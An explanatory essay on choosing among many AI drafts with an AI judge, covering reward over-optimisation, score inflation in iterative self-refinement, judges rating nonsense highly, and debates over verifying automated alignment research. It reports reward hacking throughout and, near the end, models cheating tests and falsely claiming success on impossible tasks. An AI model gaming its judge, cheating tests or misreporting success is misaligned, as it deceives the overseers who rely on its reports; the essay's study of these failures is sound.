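The KL formula turned out to give an upper limit. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that can write only two answers, each half the time. KL can't exceed log 2, or 0.69, however many drafts the model writes, but the formula gives 5.91 for a thousand drafts. A model is unlikely to write the same whole essay twice, so the formula is nearly exact for essays as long as the judge never ties. If every draft gets the same mark, the choice is random and the true KL is zero.

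True quality can change direction more than once as n grows. Khalaf and colleagues offer a theorem that it has at most one turning point, which would make the best n easy to find, but the theorem as stated is too strong. If the earlier judge with rare, huge errors gives every flawed draft the same huge bonus, the gain in true quality first rises to about 1.1 points, then falls to about 0.45 at 3,000 drafts, when the winner is usually the best of a few flawed ones. With 100,000 drafts, about a hundred have the flaw, the judge picks the best of those, and the gain is back up to 1.25. One turning point may still be common in practice, but a fall in quality doesn't prove that a larger pool would be worse still.

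A newer result connects the limit to the judge's training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, model quality as a set of independent draws from a bell curve with spread σ, and prove that

gain ≤ σ √(2 × min{KL, log(1 + 2pM)}).

M is the number of comparisons the judge learned from, and p is roughly the share of them relevant to a given prompt. More drafts raise KL, but beyond a certain point only more comparisons can raise the limit, and they raise it slowly. If every comparison is relevant, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises the limit by less than 40%.

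Aouad and colleagues tested this with a 70-billion-parameter model in place of human readers and judges of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters choosing from up to 8,192 answers. For the smallest judge, the square root of log M explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gain, log M explained 99.0%, and M itself explained only 57.1%. This is strong evidence that extra data has quickly diminishing returns, but weak evidence for the exact formula. The theorem explains why the gain levels off but not why it falls, and M has no obvious equivalent for a chat model that judges from a rubric.

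### Revising an essay for a model's approval

The closest experiment with real essays used repeated revision instead of a large pool. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) started with 23 personal essays people had written for college applications. One copy of a model acted as the judge and another as the author. The judge scored the essay from 1 to 10 on conventions (grammar and punctuation), depth, details and style, gave an overall score, and suggested improvements. The author then rewrote the essay, and the two repeated this five times. Pan and colleagues ran the experiment with GPT-3.5 and again with GPT-4, but never paired different models as author and judge.

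They also varied whether the author and the judge each saw one or three of the previous rounds, which made four combinations and 92 series of essays per model. The human graders were 23 freelancers with a background in the humanities. Three of them graded each essay, using the same rubric as the model. No grader saw two versions of the same essay, so they couldn't reward a version just for being newer.

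With GPT-3.5, the judge and the human graders scored the original essays about equally. Over the revisions, the judge's scores rose well above the human ones and stayed high, while the human scores fell in the last round. Both sets of scores kept rising only on conventions. On depth, details and style, the human scores levelled off after one revision or got worse.

Pan and colleagues also had GPT-3.5 score each version in a fresh conversation, with no access to the earlier rounds. These scores stayed close to the human ones, unlike the scores GPT-3.5 gave within the conversation that produced the essays.

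The gap was clear when author and judge saw the same number of previous rounds, and it was larger with three rounds than with one. When they saw different numbers of rounds, the gap was not statistically significant. Pan and colleagues suspect that a shared history leads both copies to misread the rubric in the same way. This is plausible, but each combination had only 23 essays, so a real gap could easily have gone undetected when the numbers differed.

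GPT-4 inflated its scores less, and the human scores for its later versions went up. Today's models may do better, though that is a guess based on two old models. The experiment suggests an easy precaution when revising the winning draft on compulsory voting, which is to request the score in a new conversation that contains only the essay and the rubric.

### High marks for nonsense

Newer models still have large errors that can be found by looking for them. The Star's *ChatGPT's taste for literary nonsense sparks alarm* (2026) reports on tests by Christoph Heilig, a researcher at Ludwig Maximilian University in Munich. Heilig began with three plain sentences about a man who walks down a rainy street and sees a surveillance camera. He then made many variations with more and more technical jargon, references to the body and film-noir atmosphere, and asked OpenAI's models to rate their literary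 quality out of ten.

The models tested, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, consistently gave higher ratings to nonsense, and turning on their reasoning features didn't prevent this. One highly rated passage combined the twilight of the gods, a cryptographic hash and "photons whispering prayers". Adding nonsense to an argument could also raise or lower its rating.

Heilig had published a similar experiment in August 2025. He later noticed that the models' responses described some of his test phrases as a "literary experiment", and suspected that OpenAI had trained the models to recognise those phrases. If so, the fix handled a few examples without removing the weakness.

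These tests haven't been peer reviewed, and they used very short texts and one company's models. Heilig was also looking for passages that would fool the models, so the results don't show how often an ordinary draft would. But a large search, or training a model on the judge's scores, also selects for whatever scores highest. Henry Shevlin, a Cambridge researcher who wasn't involved, told the news agency AFP that he wasn't sure people were very different. Human readers have praised obscure prose before.

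Six disputed short stories from February 2026 show what heavy optimisation can produce at full length. A panel of leading models put each story through hundreds of edits, ratings and comparisons, and other models that took no part also rated the results highly. The stories' creator presented them as close to the best that AI could write. When one reader objected that they were full of the bad habits of AI prose, the creator replied that they were the kind of story that language models rate as the best.

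This is one reader's opinion, and the stories were also handicapped by having to include ten required elements, which the creator said almost never leads to a story that people enjoy. Still, the high ratings from uninvolved models suggest that AI judges can agree with each other and be poor guides to what a human reader will like.

### When writers learn what the judge likes

Human writers can optimise against a judge too. Suppose a contest uses a well-known model as its judge and 200 people enter. If each entrant privately tests twenty versions on the same model and submits the one that scores highest, the judge is effectively choosing from 4,000 essays. The organiser sees only 200 and may think the pool is too small for over-optimisation to be a problem.

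Writers can optimise against a judge without cheating. If a magazine's AI judge favours short paragraphs and a personal opening, people who write that way will get published, and others will copy them. Some of this is harmless, as writers also learn the preferences of human editors. But writers can test version after version on a model at any hour, so they can discover its preferences much faster than an editor's. Shevlin cites academic journals that use language models to review submissions, and says that processes with little human oversight are "ripe for exploitation".

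When many editors use the same AI judge, it can also narrow what people read, even if nobody tries to game it. Philosophy bear warns that relying on AI alone to find good writing would create an "AI monoculture" with blind spots. If ten magazines each have a 30% chance of overlooking a strange but excellent essay, and their decisions are independent, all ten will miss it about six times in a million. If all ten use the same model with the same prompt, and it always gives the same verdict, they will all miss it 30% of the time.

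Philosophy bear did a rough check for this problem in the contest data, using ratings of five kinds of risk: bold claims, personal exposure, opposition to mainstream opinion, opposition to the readers' own values, and unusual form. The check found no clear sign that the models penalised originality. Their scores for formally unusual essays were more extreme in both directions, but not significantly more so than the readers' scores. The sample was small, and the writers didn't know that a model would score their essays, so the check can't show what people would write after a few years of such judging.

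### Which remedies fit which failures

Rare, huge errors are a reason to keep the pool small. Gao and colleagues' results also support a small pool, and stopping too early usually does less harm than going too far. Someone who wants a larger pool can test whether it helps by having a few readers compare the best of sixteen drafts with the best of two hundred, for several prompts, without knowing which is which. If the readers don't prefer the essays from the larger pools, the extra drafts waste money and may also make the essays worse.

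Khalaf and colleagues suggest keeping the large pool but choosing from it less greedily. Their soft version of best-of-n picks draft i with a probability proportional to e^(λrᵢ), where rᵢ is its score. If λ is zero, the choice is random, and if λ is very large, the method nearly always picks the top-scoring draft. In a simulation where the judge was wrong only about the top 5% of answers, the best λ gave a true reward about 10% higher than ordinary best-of-n when there were around fifty drafts or more. But finding that λ requires true scores for a sample of drafts. A company that produces thousands of essays could pay for those scores, but someone who wants one essay probably won't.

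A second judge helps correct an inflated score and errors peculiar to the first judge. In the earlier example, the first judge overrates the best of sixteen drafts by 2.6 points. If the second judge's errors are as large but unrelated, its score for that draft will be right on average. If the two judges' errors correlate at 0.5, the second judge will overrate the draft by 1.3 points on average, and at 0.9, by 2.4. The second judge must also be kept out of the search, because anyone who keeps drawing drafts until both judges approve is optimising against both.

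Pan and colleagues' fresh conversations are the best evidence for this remedy, since even the same model's scores stayed close to the human graders' when it hadn't seen the revisions. The six disputed stories count against relying on it, because models that took no part still scored them highly. The choice of second judge also matters. *Evaluating the Creativity of LLMs in Persian Literary Text Generation* (2025) found that GPT-4o tended to score AI texts above human ones, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet agreed better with human raters. Combining several judges may also help, though Aouad and colleagues cite a paper which found that such combinations "mitigate but do not eliminate" the problem. A human reader is the safest second judge, at least for the last few drafts.

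A penalty for unusual outputs targets essays unlike anything the judge has been tested on. In training, this usually means reducing the reward by a multiple of the KL divergence. Gao and colleagues found that the penalty worked much like stopping training early and didn't improve the true quality reached at a given KL divergence. They warned that this result might depend on their settings.

Kwa and colleagues explain how a penalty on KL divergence could fail to prevent the worst cases. Suppose a model writes a particular worthless essay once in a million tries, and training raises that rate to 1%. The KL divergence is only about 0.08, less than half the 0.19 for choosing the better of two drafts. If the judge scores the worthless essay highly enough, the average reward rises sharply while the penalty barely changes.

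Penalising one known flaw isn't enough either. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found over-optimisation even in methods that train directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. Correcting for length didn't stop it and may have made it worse. With essays, the best draft may well be unusual, so it is better to have a person read the odd ones than to mark them down automatically.

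Changing the criteria should help when a model or a writer has learned to satisfy a fixed rubric. Motwani and colleagues' training method offers some support, since it kept improving stories after training with a fixed rubric had stalled. But the method also compared stories in pairs, which may explain most of the difference. A contest could keep part of its rubric secret and change it each year, though writers could still learn any preference that the judge has under every rubric. Nobody seems to have tested this with human writers.

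Narrowing of taste needs a different remedy, because even an accurate judge can cause it. Philosophy bear advises that AI should be only one of the ways writing comes to public attention. Magazines could use different models and prompts, but this would help only as far as those models miss different essays. Magazines could also set aside a few places for pieces that an editor loved and the judge ranked low.

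## What can a judge do when nobody can check whether an essay is right?

A judge can still catch mistakes that somebody knows how to check for, and it can point a reader to the weak steps in an argument. It can't establish that the winning essay's main claim is true, and picking the most convincing draft may even yield a less sound essay. This hardly matters for a contest entry, but it matters a lot for a research proposal that will take two years to carry out or a plan for keeping a powerful AI system safe.

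### When the judge sees only persuasiveness

Suppose a judge ranks sixteen essays on whether citizens have a moral duty to vote, and its scores depend entirely on how persuasive the essays are. Best-of-16 then raises persuasiveness by 1.77 standard deviations. What happens to soundness depends on how the two qualities go together in the pool. If they are jointly normal with correlation ρ, a draft that is z standard deviations more persuasive than average is, on average, ρz standard deviations sounder. Choosing the best of n therefore changes soundness by

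ρ × e(n).

| Correlation (ρ) | Change in soundness, best of 16 | Change in soundness, best of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | +0.53 | +0.97 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.3 | −0.53 | −0.97 |

In the bottom row, the draft the judge picks from sixteen is less sound than a fresh draft by the same model about 65% of the time. Selection does harm even when the judge chooses between only two drafts, because it measures the wrong thing perfectly. This differs from the usual pattern of over-optimisation, in which a little selection helps before too much does harm.

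Nobody knows what ρ is for essays. It could well be positive, since muddled arguments often make muddled prose and readers notice contradictions. But a careful essay on the duty to vote has to address how a single vote almost never changes an election, and a bolder draft that skips the problem may be more convincing. Filtering can also make ρ negative. If someone discards only the drafts that are neither persuasive nor sound, every unpersuasive draft that remains is sound.

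Most judges presumably notice soundness to some degree. Suppose the score is w times soundness plus (1 − w) times persuasiveness, both in standard deviations. With ρ = −0.3, the covariance between score and soundness is

w − 0.3(1 − w),

which is above zero only if w is more than 0.3/1.3, or about 23%. A judge that gives soundness a fifth of the weight would still pick slightly less sound essays than a coin flip would.

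The little evidence on how judges react to the visible signs of an argument is mixed. In an exploratory check on the review contest, Philosophy bear found that the AI scores were slightly lower for essays with more causal connectives, such as "therefore" and "because", whereas jonasmoman had noticed models overrating formal notation. Philosophy bear ran many such comparisons on a small sample and warns against relying on any of them. Counting connectives also can't show whether a judge follows the reasoning.

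### Errors that the generator and the judge share

A larger pool of drafts can't remove an error that the judge doesn't recognise. Suppose 80% of a model's drafts rest on the same fallacy, and the fallacy has no effect on the judge's scores. The winner then has an 80% chance of containing it, whether the judge chose from sixteen drafts or a thousand.

The problem is worse if the judge finds the fallacy convincing, as it might if the same model wrote the drafts. Suppose the fallacy adds one standard deviation to a draft's score, and the scores otherwise follow a bell curve. A single draft avoids the fallacy 20% of the time, but the highest-scoring of sixteen drafts avoids it only about 3% of the time, and the highest-scoring of a thousand about 0.7%.

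Adding judges reduces only the errors they don't share. If the judges' errors correlate at 0.5, the averaging formula given earlier implies that at least half of one judge's error variance remains however many judges vote. Scoring more essays by the same writer has a similar limit. Philosophy bear suggests scoring ten essays per writer instead of one to find good writers, but notes that this may help less than it seems to, because the model could make the same mistake about all ten.

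### Research ideas that people later tried

Research ideas are useful for testing such judgements because people can carry them out and see the results. In 2024, Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto at Stanford University recruited more than 100 researchers in natural language processing, the part of AI that deals with text. Some wrote research ideas, and others reviewed these alongside ideas from an AI system. The system had produced many candidates and used a model to rank them. The reviewers, who weren't told which ideas came from the AI, rated its ideas as more novel than the human ones but slightly less feasible.

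In a 2025 follow-up, 43 researchers each spent more than 100 hours carrying out a randomly assigned idea, then wrote a short paper. When reviewers rated the finished projects, scores for the AI ideas had fallen significantly more than scores for the human ideas on novelty, excitement, effectiveness and overall quality. The AI ideas lost their lead, and the human ideas scored higher on many measures.

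So even experts can overrate an idea on paper, and a judge that predicted their ratings perfectly would have made the same mistake. But neither study compared the AI-ranked ideas with AI ideas picked at random, so we can't tell whether the ranking selected better or worse ideas than chance. The models were also much weaker than current ones.

Philosophy bear would like AI to help researchers find important new papers in materials science, policy analysis and pharmacology. Materials science seems a fairly safe place to try this, since experiments will eventually test an overrated paper, while an overrated argument about the duty to vote may never face a comparable test.

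### The dispute over alignment research

The most detailed argument about whether checking is easier than producing concerns *AI alignment*, the attempt to make AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. One plan is to have AI do most of the alignment research. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith uses Jan Leike's term "alignment MVP" (for "minimum viable product") for AI that safely does this research at least as well as top human experts. To build and rely on such an AI, people must be able to tell good research from bad.

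Supporters of the plan say recognising a promising alignment idea is much easier than coming up with one. Critics reply that searching for proposals that impress a reviewer also favours proposals that fool the reviewer.

This problem seems more serious in some fields than in others. In mathematics, physics and computer science, people can recognise much more good work than they can produce, even without a formal statement of the problem. In other fields, everything depends on complicated judgements, and searching for clever arguments doesn't achieve much. One view is that alignment falls somewhere in the middle. Critics answer that the easy fields are easy because they have precise definitions of what they study, and alignment mostly doesn't. The reply is that good definitions are easier to recognise than to invent, even though recognising them can be difficult.

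Both sides cite cryptography. Supporters say it is clearly easier to recognise a good cipher, or a good attack on one, than to invent it. Critics point to AES, a very widely used cipher. Designing it may have taken only a tenth as much effort as learning which attacks a cipher must withstand, and there is still no proof that it is secure. Both sides could be right, because checking may be quick once people know what to check for, but learning that can take most of the effort. For an essay on the duty to vote, nobody has a list of the objections its argument must withstand.

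Supporters also say that if checking proposals weren't easier than producing them, human researchers would struggle to persuade anyone to adopt their good ones. Critics worry that persuading people is too easy, because people readily accept informal arguments with hidden flaws, as the history of philosophy shows. A cautious reviewer can look for the flaws, and then for flaws in the objections, but there is no obvious point at which it is safe to stop.

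The critics also make a counting argument. Suppose 2²⁰⁰ possible proposals would look promising to a reviewer, but only 2¹⁰⁰ of those would work. A promising proposal picked at random would then have a 1 in 2¹⁰⁰ chance of working, and picking the most promising-looking one wouldn't improve the odds. Supporters object that by the same argument people would almost never write good proposals, yet they sometimes do. The critics answer that human researchers have some insight into how they reached their ideas, and that nobody has selected their honest mistakes for passing review.

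This suggests that the size of the pool matters in an essay search. Choosing among sixteen drafts by a model that mostly tries to argue well is a lot like reading sixteen human essays. The critics have in mind something closer to picking the most convincing draft out of a million.

### Accepting nothing bad, or finding something good

Part of the disagreement comes from confusing the ability to recognise at least some good proposals with the much harder ability to reject every bad one. The second ability matters more if a single bad proposal could do great damage, because computing power can make up for missed good proposals but not for accepted bad ones.

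For example, suppose 10% of a model's essays are sound. A strict checker approves 1% of the sound essays and none of the unsound ones. In a pool of 1,000 essays, it will approve only one on average, but any essay it approves is sound. A second checker approves 90% of the sound essays and 10% of the unsound ones. It is right 90% of the time, but half of the essays it approves are unsound. With more drafts, it would approve more essays, but about half of them would still be unsound.

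Being good at rejecting bad papers is not enough, because a reviewer who easily spots them may still be unable to tell a brilliant proposal from one with a subtle but fatal flaw.

In *All of Wei Dai's Comments + Replies*, Dai expects that AI systems people can control but not trust would help with the parts of alignment that are easy to verify, but that the philosophically confusing, hard-to-verify parts would still delay the work as a whole. An AI-assisted essay could likewise have accurate figures and a main argument that nobody can verify.

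### Which kinds of work people can check

Carlsmith divides research by how people evaluate it. The last column below applies the division to an essay on voting.

| Kind of work | How people evaluate it | In alignment | In an essay on voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Number go up" | A clear numerical measure | Reducing how often a model flatters its users | Getting the turnout figures right |
| Normal science | Experiments and predictions, or formal methods such as proof | Testing how a model's training carries over to new situations | Whether fines raise turnout |
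| Conceptual research | Thinking and arguing | Working out what could go wrong and what the overall strategy should be | Whether citizens have a duty to vote |

Carlsmith thinks people have a good record of evaluating normal science but a fairly weak record with conceptual research, where disagreements last a very long time. He is most optimistic about automating alignment research that people can check by experiment. AIs could then run huge numbers of experiments on methods of evaluation, and people could use the best methods to evaluate conceptual research. He also suspects that reaching an alignment MVP won't require major conceptual advances that nobody can test.

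One optimistic result comes from *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), which covers ten alignment failures that researchers can measure with public benchmarks or automated audits. According to the paper, the results may not carry over to open-ended research that is hard to supervise, and even these measures are only stand-ins for how a model behaves in real use.

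Carlsmith also distinguishes evaluating an output from evaluating the process that produced it. A reader who can't check a string theory textbook may still trust it because professors wrote it. A researcher can often tell that a colleague is sincerely trying to get things right, but this is harder to know about a model.

Best-of-n selection makes evidence about the process less useful. Suppose a careful audit finds that a model hides a weak step in only 2% of its essays. That is reassuring if the model writes only one essay. But if hiding a weak step makes an essay much more convincing, the essay a judge picks from a hundred may well be one of the two or so that hide one. The audit would have to cover essays selected this way as well as ordinary drafts.

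### Mistakes that reviewers are likely to miss

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute are less optimistic than Carlsmith. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), they argue that automated research could convince people that a dangerous AI system is safe, even if no AI is trying to sabotage the work. They are concerned about "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", which have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed.

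Even research that looks empirical contains tasks whose answers nobody can check. Researchers can't safely release a possibly dangerous AI system to see what it does, so they test a substitute, such as whether it answers honestly in an evaluation. Somebody then has to judge what the result implies about how the system would behave after release. An essay on compulsory voting requires the same kind of judgment when it uses Australian turnout to predict what would happen in Britain.

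Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons why mistakes in AI research may be harder to catch than mistakes in human research:

- Training on human approval removes the mistakes that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they don't.
- Models make mistakes that people wouldn't make, so reviewers may not look for them. An AI researcher might, for instance, give a test file a name that reveals to the model that someone is testing it.
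- Models with the same weights, data and training tend to make the same mistakes.
- There may be far too much research to read, or arguments that no human can follow.

The first reason applies directly to best-of-n, because choosing the draft a reviewer likes most also discards the drafts with visible mistakes. This is usually an improvement, but it makes a flawless appearance weaker evidence that the winner is sound than it would be for a single draft.

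Correct evidence can also lead to a wrong conclusion. Suppose someone starts with even odds that an essay's thesis is true, and three arguments each favour it by 4 to 1. If the arguments are independent, the odds become 64 to 1, or about 98%. If all three depend on the same assumption, the odds may be only 4 to 1, or 80%. A judge that counts good arguments will prefer a draft with three such arguments to a draft with one, even if the second and third add nothing.

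Physicists accepted for decades that light travels through an invisible medium called the ether, until experiments and a better theory changed their minds. Bowkis and colleagues use this example to show that science can recover from poor judgement when later work exposes it. They doubt that alignment can rely on this, because people who wrongly believe a system is safe could cause harm before anyone finds the error. Most essays are less dangerous, but many are also tested much less than scientific theories.

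Their paper is an argument and doesn't measure how often mistakes go undetected, but it does cite some that people detected. Given an impossible programming task, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success in 29% of samples. People could catch these because they knew the task was impossible, an advantage nobody has with an essay on an open question.

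### Criticism and debate

A judge may do better if another model first looks for flaws. In the simplest version, this critic writes the best objection it can find to each leading draft, and the judge decides whether the objection is valid. In a debate, another model also defends the draft. People then only need to be better at checking with AI help than models are at making convincing mistakes, which is a weaker requirement than catching every mistake unaided.

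Suppose half the leading drafts are sound, and the critic's objections lead the judge to reject 60% of the unsound drafts and 20% of the sound ones. Of every hundred drafts, 40 sound and 20 unsound ones survive, so the sound share rises from 50% to 67%. A second critic with the same skill and independent errors would raise it to 80%. If the second critic raises exactly the same objections as the first, the share stays at 67%.

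The critic should therefore differ from the generator and the judge as much as possible. It also helps to ask the critic for objections that someone can test. If the critic says "this step assumes that people who abstain are uninformed, and the essay gives no evidence for it", a judge can look for the evidence. An objection such as "the argument lacks nuance" is hard to test and applies to nearly any essay.

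Carlsmith doubts that a large team of untrained online workers could evaluate new work in string theory, even if the task were split into small pieces and AI debaters explained the issues. He thinks evaluation is more likely to succeed when the work is at the level of top human experts than when it is far beyond them. Bowkis and colleagues say that debate has no good way yet to combine pieces of evidence that share assumptions. Even if each side wins the points it deserves to win, the judge could count the same assumption more than once.

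### Checking an essay claim by claim

Splitting an essay into separate claims and checking each one works best for figures, dates, quotations and summaries of other people's views. A search could reject any essay that fails one of these checks, however well it reads.

Checking an essay one claim at a time has two difficulties. First, small error rates add up. If twenty checks each have an independent 5% chance of a wrong verdict, at least one will be wrong about 64% of the time. Second, an essay can be unsound even if every claim in it is true. For example, voters may know more about politics than non-voters, and compulsory voting may turn non-voters into voters, but it doesn't follow that compulsory voting makes people better informed. The judge also has to check the steps between the claims, which are often the hardest part to check.

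Checking everything is also expensive. Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-Evidence*, propose checking only the claims that could change which candidate wins. The method works like this:

1. It starts with an ordinary best-of-n ranking.
2. It lists the checkable claims and records whether each candidate asserts, denies or ignores each one.
3. It chooses the check with the highest expected value for its cost.
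4. It raises the candidates that the result supports and lowers the ones it contradicts.
5. It repeats this until the budget runs out or no remaining check seems worth the cost.

Suppose ten of the sixteen drafts about voting claim that fines raise turnout, two deny it and four don't mention it. A single check of the evidence would change the standing of twelve drafts. If all sixteen made the claim, the check couldn't change the winner, so the method would skip it. Someone who plans to publish the essay should still check the claim, because the evidence could show that no draft is fit to use.

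In theory, applying each check to many candidates at once can greatly reduce the number of checks needed. Zhang and colleagues describe a pool of 64 candidates that covers every combination of answers to six yes-or-no questions, though real drafts don't cover the possibilities this neatly. Six checks, one per question, identify the correct candidate, whereas checking whole candidates one at a time takes about 60 checks to have a 95% chance of finding it.

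The gains in practice were small. Zhang and colleagues tested the method on four sets of questions about medical images, with sixteen answers per question. It was 0.26 to 0.58 percentage points more accurate than taking the most common answer, and on two of the four sets the gain could easily have been chance. It clearly beat checking claims at random on only one set. They also tuned the method on the same data they used to test it, which tends to make the measured accuracy too high.

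Breaking answers into single claims didn't help, partly because the model was poor at checking the claims. Its verdicts on single claims scored between 0.50 and 0.54 at telling right answers from wrong ones, where 0.5 is chance. Its verdicts on whole answers scored 0.61 to 0.72. On three of the sets, a model of the same class also helped decide which answers were correct, so shared errors may have inflated the scores for whole answers. But the pattern was similar on the fourth set, which had a fixed answer key.

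On that fourth set, the most common answer was wrong for 1,333 questions. For 706 of those, none of the sixteen answers was right, so checking them could not have helped.

These questions had known answers, and nobody seems to have tested the method on essays. Essays might suit it better in one way, because looking up official turnout statistics is much more reliable than having a model read a medical scan. But a lookup can't do much to settle whether there is a duty to vote.

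### Critics whom readers would defer to

Another check is to compare the AI judge with the small group of critics that Philosophy bear proposed, whom readers would defer to. If the judge agrees with those critics, readers have a reason to trust it even when they disagree with it.

The critics would need to rate the essays without seeing the readers' votes or the judge's scores. Agreement between the judge and the critics wouldn't by itself show that the judge detects more than popularity, because both might agree with the readers. Suppose the judge's scores correlate 0.76 with the readers' ranking, as in the contest experiment, and the readers' ranking correlates 0.6 with the critics' (an invented figure). A judge that detected only popularity would be expected to correlate with the critics at about 0.76 × 0.6, or 0.46. If it reached 0.65, it would probably be detecting something that the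 critics value and the readers miss.

This is a good way to test for expert judgement without an organiser deciding who counts as an expert, but it is less convincing as a test of soundness. Readers may defer to critics who are famous or who share their politics, and critics can share a mistake, as models can. It would probably work best when the critics know things that readers don't, as housing economists do about rent control. Readers of essays on the duty to vote would first have to agree on which philosophers to trust, and many would choose the ones who already agree with them.

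### Testing AI philosophy

A committee of philosophers will judge AI-written essays in the AI Philosophy Competition, which Zachary Goodsell and Elliott Thornley organise. The results are due at the end of January 2027. The top three essays will win $3,000, $2,000 and $1,000.

Every entrant must also submit a report on how they produced the essay, and there is another $5,000 for creative methods. These reports could be more informative than the essays. If most winners generated many drafts and had a model choose among them, that would be evidence that selection works in philosophy, but only weak evidence, because people who run large searches may also write the best prompts or know the most philosophy.

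Jacob Pfau, one of Bowkis's co-authors, designed an earlier test. Its rules appear in *Will an AI produce encyclopedia-worthy philosophy by 2026?*, a question on Manifold, a site where people bet play money on predictions. Three judges with some training in philosophy would each read short summaries of four ideas, one from an AI and three from the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy*, a standard reference work. They would rank the ideas by how impressed they would be if a peer had come up with them. The AI would pass if at least two judges ranked its idea third or better.

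This is a lenient test. If the AI's ideas were exactly as impressive as the encyclopedia's, each judge would put the AI's idea last a quarter of the time, and the AI would pass about 84% of the time. It would still pass half the time if each judge had a 50% chance of putting its idea last. Pfau would also consult another judge to choose the AI ideas most likely to succeed, so the test allows a lot of human selection. The test also measures how impressive an idea is, which isn't the same as whether it is right.

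Pfau planned to recruit the judges in late 2025. In February 2026 the market still showed no result, and bettors gave the AI a 15% chance.

Neither test measures what an AI judge adds. But the competition allows three essays per entrant, so someone could submit one draft chosen by a model, one they chose themselves and one chosen at random, and ask the committee how the three compared.
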